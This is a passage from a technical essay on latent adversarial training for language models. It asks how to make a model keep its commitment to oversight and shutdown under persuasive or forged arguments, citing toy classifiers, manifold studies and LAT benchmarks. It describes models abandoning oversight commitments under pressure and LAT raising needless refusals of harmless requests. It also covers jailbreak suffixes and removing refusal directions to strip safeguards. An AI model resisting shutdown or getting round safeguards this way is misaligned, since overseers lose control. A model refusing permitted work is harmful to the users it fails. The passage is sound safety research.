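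A test therefore needs at least two numbers. Let u be the share of unsound arguments that make the model abandon its commitment, and v the share of sound arguments to which it responds appropriately. Suppose a model starts at u = 60% and v = 70%. One kind of training lowers u to 10% and v to 15%, and another lowers them to 20% and 65%. An attack success rate measures only u, so it would favour the first, even though that model now responds appropriately to only 15% of sound arguments. Over-refusal tests look for a related fault but use harmless requests, so they don't measure v either.

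Consistency training makes the choice explicit, because the developer has to decide what the plain prompt contains. If it contains only the operator's two sentences, the model learns to reply as though nobody had argued with it, and it will ignore the warning about the records along with the moral pressure. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. A developer could instead put the warning in both prompts and the moral pressure in only one. This would train the model to finish its notes, including the warning, the same way with or without the pressure.

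## What training against unreachable states costs

According to the University of Oxford proposal, models lose general ability when they are trained against attacked states that no prompt can produce. But almost every state in an attack's ball is unreachable in the strict sense, so unreachability alone can't explain the loss. The loss depends on what the model has to give up to behave well in those states. For example, a model becomes less useful if it learns to resist moral pressure by also disregarding sound warnings.

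The measurements below come from image classifiers, text classifiers and chat models that face harmful requests. None of them concerns a commitment to oversight.

### A classifier with a spare coordinate

Suppose a model has only two activations, r and u, and has to sort inputs into two classes. Real inputs give r = 1 in the first class and r = −1 in the second, and u is always 0. The model computes the score

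$$w_r\,r+w_u\,u$$

and picks the first class if the score is positive. Because u is always 0, ordinary training has no reason to prefer one value of w_u to another. Say it ends with w_r = 1 and w_u = 3.

A latent attack can exploit the second weight. Adding −0.15 to r and −0.45 to u, a change of length 0.47, lowers the score of a first-class input from 1 to −0.5, and the model gets it wrong. No real input has u = −0.45, so this failure never happens in use. If we train against every attack of length up to ε anyway, the worst score for a first-class input is

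$$w_r-\varepsilon\sqrt{w_r^2+w_u^2}$$

For any positive w_r, this is highest when w_u is 0. Training therefore removes the weight on u. The added robustness is useless, but the scores of real inputs don't change.

With w_u at 0, the worst score is w_r(1 − ε), so at ε = 0.9 the model classifies every point in both balls correctly. At ε = 1, the balls around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) meet at (0, 0), and no classifier can put that point in both classes. With a larger ε, the balls overlap and more points have this conflict. The points (1, 0.9) and (0, 0) are both unreachable, but only (0, 0) causes a conflict, because it is equally close to both classes. In this example, all the harm comes from unreachable states that resemble the other class.

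### When one weight has two jobs

Training could discard the weight on u because the model used it for nothing else. Now suppose the model has a single weight for both coordinates, so that its score is w(r + u). An attack that changes r and u equally can change their sum by ε√2, and the worst score becomes

$$w\,(1-\sqrt2\,\varepsilon)$$

This is negative once ε exceeds about 0.71. At ε = 0.8, the usual loss under attack is lowest when w is 0, so the model performs at chance on real inputs that it used to classify perfectly. If the attack could have changed only r, the worst score would have been 0.2w and the model would have kept its accuracy. The complaint about waste is right here, because the model lost that accuracy through training against changes to u that no input can cause.

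Language models are closer to this second case, because the same matrices process every kind of text. Developers often restrict the training further. Assogba and colleagues train low-rank adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. At their rank of 64, the adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 524,288 adjustable numbers, about 3% as many as the matrix itself. A repair for an unreachable state then leaves less of this small capacity for repairs that matter, although a small adapter can also do less damage.

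In the shutdown case, the classes can conflict even when every state involved is reachable. Suppose a forged shutdown notice produces a state at distance 5 from the state a genuine notice produces. A latent attack with a budget of 6 can reach the forged notice's state, and training then teaches the model to comply in that state too. Confining the search to reachable states wouldn't prevent this, because the forged notice is an input that produces that state.

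### Attacks on and off the manifold

Researchers studying image classifiers faced the same question earlier and described it in terms of manifolds. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, but if it shows the letter A in a given typeface, six numbers can describe it: two for position, two for slant, one for size and one for rotation. As these numbers vary, the pictures trace out a thin, curved surface in the larger space, which researchers call, often loosely, a manifold. A picture of the letter covered in random speckle lies off this surface.

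Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, describe a dataset built this way, with ten letters in 1,000 typefaces and 112 transformations of each. Because they know the manifold exactly, they can measure how far an attack strays from it. Ordinary attacks, which change pixels directly, left the manifold, often at nearly a right angle. Attacks that changed the numbers used to generate an image and then redrew it stayed on the manifold and could also fool the classifier.

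They explain the right angle by noting that a well-trained classifier has a loss near zero on all natural pictures. The loss therefore hardly changes along the manifold, and its gradient has to point away from the surface. Something similar probably happens with latent attacks. If a model accepts every short shutdown notice, its loss is flat among the states that such notices produce, and the search will start by moving away from them. A page of argument might produce a natural state in which the model resists, but the gradient at the short notice won't necessarily point towards that state.

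Stutz and colleagues also found that classifiers with fewer errors on new pictures resisted on-manifold attacks better, but that robustness to ordinary attacks was largely independent of those errors. Their paper, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), concludes that robustness to ordinary attacks and accuracy on new data need not conflict, since more training data improved accuracy without making a given model less robust. This fits the first version of the two-coordinate example, where the attacked direction carried no information the classifier needed.

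Lin, Lau and colleagues tried both kinds of training on more realistic pictures in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020). They trained an image generator on about 69,000 photographs in ten classes, then replaced each photograph with the closest picture the generator could draw, so that every picture lay exactly on a known manifold. On-manifold training raised accuracy on unaltered pictures, but pixel attacks still broke the classifier. Training against pixel attacks likewise didn't protect against on-manifold attacks. Training against both kinds of attack gave about the same robustness to the usual pixel attacks as training against those alone, and 10% better accuracy against some attacks not used in training, such as simulated fog.

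This may be a reason not to confine attacks to natural states, though the analogy with LAT is imperfect. Anyone can send a classifier a picture off the manifold, so such pictures are a real threat, but a user can't send a language model an arbitrary vector of activations. The nearest equivalent for text is an optimised suffix, which people wouldn't write naturally but can paste into a prompt. Training only against attacks confined to natural activations might well leave a model vulnerable to such suffixes. That matters less for persuasive arguments, because they are ordinary text.

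### Where in the network attacks leave the manifold

How much of an attack lies off the manifold also depends on the layer and the type of model. In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) approximated the manifold at each layer by the main directions in which its activations vary, and measured how much of an adversarial example lay outside those directions. In BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that read text but don't generate it, the off-manifold share rose with depth. In vision models and in text generators such as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, it was highest in the first layer. Casper and colleagues attack Llama-2 at layer 4, so by this measure their attacks probably lie further off the manifold than attacks at later layers would.

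Off-manifold training does not always harm a model. Altinisik and colleagues found a counterexample when they trained BERT against attacks on its last layer and compared the result with ordinary training. The test attacks swapped words in the text, and the last two columns of the table give average accuracy over three such attacks.

| Model and task | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | With last-layer attacks | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | With last-layer attacks |
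|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | 94.5% | 94.6% | 34.2% | 73.5% |
| BERT, film reviews | 92.2% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 67.4% |
| BERT, business reviews | 97.0% | 97.0% | 8.0% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 94.0% | 93.5% | 3.8% | 72.9% |

Clean accuracy barely changed, although most of the attacked states were probably unnatural, and the gain carried over to real text. The result resembles the case in the two-coordinate example where training against unreachable states does no harm, partly because of how the experiment was set up. Training updated only the layers after the attacked one, so it couldn't damage the rest of the network. The classifier also has only a few classes to tell apart, whereas a chat model has thousands of abilities to lose.

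### Ability and needless refusals in chat models

Two papers with the same lead author measured the side effects of targeted LAT in chat models. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted the models' refusals of harmless requests from OR-Bench that sound close to harmful ones. They measured ability with tests of science questions, truthfulness and school mathematics. The ability columns below show the average of the three scores.

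| Model | Harmless requests refused, before | After LAT | Ability, before | After LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.4% | 38.4% | 63.9% | 61.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.7% | 32.3% | 58.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 28.3% | 79.4% | 75.1% |

Ability falls modestly, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. Needless refusals rise much more, by 24 to 31 points on OR-Bench, though the rise would be smaller in everyday use because the benchmark's questions were chosen to be borderline.

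The figure for Mistral is doubtful. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mistral refused only 4.67% of OR-Bench requests after LAT. Its figure for Llama-3 (38.44%) agrees with the other paper's, and its figure for Qwen (21.51%) is somewhat lower than the other paper's. The average ability scores after LAT are the same in both papers to one decimal place, which suggests that the trained models are the same and refusals were counted differently. It would be unsafe to quote either Mistral figure alone.

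*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports a heavier loss, with a utility score of only 0.13 for Llama 2 after LAT. It also reports a significant loss of utility after training with attacks on the input embeddings. It says LAT recipes use about 150,000 harmless examples alongside 4,500 harmful ones, so including many harmless examples evidently doesn't guarantee that a model stays useful.

Unreachable states may not be the main cause of the needless refusals. OR-Bench requests are designed to resemble harmful ones, so refusals increased most where one would expect the regions of perturbed activations around harmful and harmless requests to overlap. Methods without latent attacks also increased needless refusals. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, ROSI, which edits the weights with a single vector, raised refusals of harmless requests to between 31% and 36%. Chen and colleagues propose a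 defence in that paper that corrects the model's activations during use and leaves its weights unchanged. It raised Llama-3's refusals of harmless requests from 7.4% to 16.6%. A badly placed boundary between harmful and harmless requests can explain that increase, but a shortage of capacity in the weights can't, since the defence doesn't change them.

There is also evidence that LAT harms performance on clean data less than adversarial training at the input does. Casper and colleagues compared it with training on altered pixels or perturbed word embeddings, and LAT usually gave the better combination of robustness and clean performance. For images, all the best trade-offs came from LAT runs. The one clear exception was trojan removal with one of the two conversation datasets. These results don't contradict the figures from Chen and colleagues, who compare LAT with the original model, because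 LAT may harm a model less than training at the input does and still harm it considerably. For chat models, Casper and colleagues also measured clean performance by the loss on desirable answers, which may not reveal that a model has begun to refuse borderline questions.

### A change in how the model represents refusal

LAT can have side effects that neither ability tests nor refusal counts detect. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B: the released chat model, one trained further with embedding attacks, and one trained with latent attacks at layer 4. They took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, subtracted the activations on the harmless instruction from those on the harmful one, and looked for the main directions in the differences.

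In the released model, the first direction accounted for 49% of the variance and the second for 5%. After LAT, the shares were 54% and 20%, so refusal involved the second direction much more than before. Together, the two directions captured about 74% of the variance, up from 54%, and they described the difference between harmful and harmless instructions better in the LAT model than in the others.

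That helps an attacker who can edit activations. Abbas and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from its own activations, removed it at every layer and token, and asked each model 520 harmful questions. The model trained with embedding attacks still refused 38.1% of them, the released model 20.4% and the LAT model 16.9%. The difference between the released model and the LAT model could be chance, but the difference between the two adversarially trained models is too large for that. The LAT model refused more often when the direction came from another model.

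LAT trains a model against pushes on its activations, but it gave no clear protection against this one. An ordinary user can't remove a direction, so LAT could make a model easier to persuade only indirectly. If a commitment to oversight also came to depend on one or two directions, an argument that shifted them might undo more of the commitment at once. This is a guess about arguments, because Abbas and colleagues studied only one model and one kind of refusal.

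They also noticed that harmful and harmless instructions became harder to tell apart in plots of the LAT model's activations. They read this as a sign of more complex encoding. The overlap would also fit an increase in needless refusals, which they didn't measure.

### Keeping attacks realistic

The easiest constraint to apply is to clip attacked activations to the range in the current batch, as Casper and colleagues do. In the two-coordinate example, a batch of real inputs has r between −1 and 1 and u equal to 0. If each coordinate has its own limits, clipping prevents every change to u but still allows the point (0, 0). It therefore removes the attacks on u that ruined the classifier with a shared weight. For the classifier with separate weights, it removes the attacks that were harmless to train against and keeps the ones that caused the conflict. If a single pair of limits applies to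 all coordinates, u can move anywhere between −1 and 1, so clipping prevents almost no attacks.

Casper and colleagues clipped every attack, so their experiments can't show whether clipping helped. Clipping also limits each feature separately, so an attack may still raise two features together that never rise together in real text.

A second approach rescales the attack. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) normalises each perturbation to match the statistics of the model's own activations, so the output is less likely to become nonsense. It reports that training on these perturbations improves robustness without harming general performance. But matching these statistics is a weak test of realism, because a vector can have the right average and spread and still point in a direction that no text produces.

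DAT (distribution-aware training) is more realistic still. It generates adversarial prompts and builds its latent training on them. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen and colleagues compared DAT with four other methods: targeted LAT; ReFAT, which trains against removal of the refusal feature; Deep-Refusal, which removes refusal directions at random layers and tokens; and their own method, which searches for many different directions at once. Each pair of figures below gives the average harmfulness of the model's answers over seven attacks, on a scale from 0 to 100, followed by the percentage of harmless OR-Bench requests it refused.

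| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 15.7 / 10.0 | 50.8 / 1.2 | 29.4 / 5.6 |
| Targeted LAT | 6.6 / 38.4 | 12.7 / 4.7 | 10.2 / 21.5 |
| ReFAT | 7.2 / 29.9 | 12.1 / 3.6 | 8.9 / 16.7 |
| Deep-Refusal | 6.7 / 32.3 | 11.9 / 3.9 | 9.0 / 18.1 |
| DAT | 6.3 / 27.4 | 10.9 / 3.3 | 8.7 / 15.4 |
| Many directions | 4.2 / 19.5 | 5.3 / 4.2 | 4.1 / 12.5 |

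Compared with targeted LAT, DAT lowered both figures in all three models and kept slightly more ability. Its largest improvement in Mistral and Qwen was against TAP, whose readable prompts make it the closest of the seven attacks to persuasion. The harmfulness score against TAP fell from 19.3 to 14.1 in Mistral and from 17.7 to 12.7 in Qwen, but hardly changed in Llama. These results are the best available sign that realistic attacks help, and they agree with the earlier finding that starting from persuasive rewordings made latent-style training much more effective. But DAT and targeted LAT differ in more than realism, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of leaving out unreachable states.

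The last row of the table makes it hard to attribute the better results to realism alone. Chen and colleagues' own method isn't constrained to natural activations, yet it had the lowest harmfulness scores, and the fewest needless refusals in two of the three models. It adds as many as 512 different vectors at an early layer, each chosen to cause a large change at a later layer that is consistent across prompts and different from the changes the other vectors cause. Much of the method's advantage came from its results against one attack, which disguises requests as computer code.

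The refusal rate may be low partly because this method, unlike the recipe of Sheshadri and colleagues, also attacks activations on harmless requests and trains the model to answer them as the original model did. In the two-coordinate example, this means protecting both classes instead of one. Its training also included 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench, separate from the test prompts, which would have helped it on that benchmark.

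ReFAT caused fewer needless refusals than targeted LAT in all three models, even though its attacks make harmful requests look like harmless ones inside the model. If colliding classes were the whole explanation, ReFAT should have caused more. How the classes collide must therefore depend on details such as the strength of the attack and the mix of training data.

No published method seems to guarantee that an attacked state is reachable, as the Oxford proposal would like to do.

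### What a constraint leaves out

Every one of these constraints relies on examples of real activations, and those come from text that somebody already had. Return to the classifier with w_r = 1 and w_u = 3, and suppose that deployment brings a new kind of first-class input with r = 1 and u = −0.8. Nobody foresaw it, and every training input had u = 0. Its score is

$$1+3\times(-0.8)=-1.4$$

so the original classifier gets it wrong. Training against a ball of radius 0.9 would have set w_u to 0 and fixed the error in advance. Training with attacks clipped to u = 0 would have left it in place. What looked like waste was the protection against unforeseen inputs for which developers wanted LAT in the first place.

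A useful constraint would exclude states that no text can produce and keep those that nobody has yet produced, but both kinds are missing from the recorded examples. Chen and colleagues measured one side of this problem in *Steering Beyond the Support*. For each of six families of jailbreak, they found the ten main directions of the real activations, then checked how much of the activations simulated by a search lay in those directions. When the search only tried to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase, this overlap grew for a few families and soon levelled off. When the search looked for varied directions, the overlap kept growing for all six, and jailbreaks succeeded less often. However, the measure uses only the 20 simulated states that match each family best. The rest could all be useless without lowering the score, so the measure can show what a search misses but not how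 much of its effort is wasted.

The Oxford proposal is meant to avoid the trade-off by excluding unreachable states and then searching further out. But the right answer changes with distance. An unreachable state has no right answer, so training the model to accept a shutdown there may be pointless but isn't a mistake. Some of the distant reachable states around a shutdown notice correspond to forged notices and valid warnings about patients' records. Training on those states with the reply written for the plain notice would teach the model to ignore the reasons it should consider. Developers who widen the search among reachable states therefore need to know which text each state corresponds to, so they can write the right reply.
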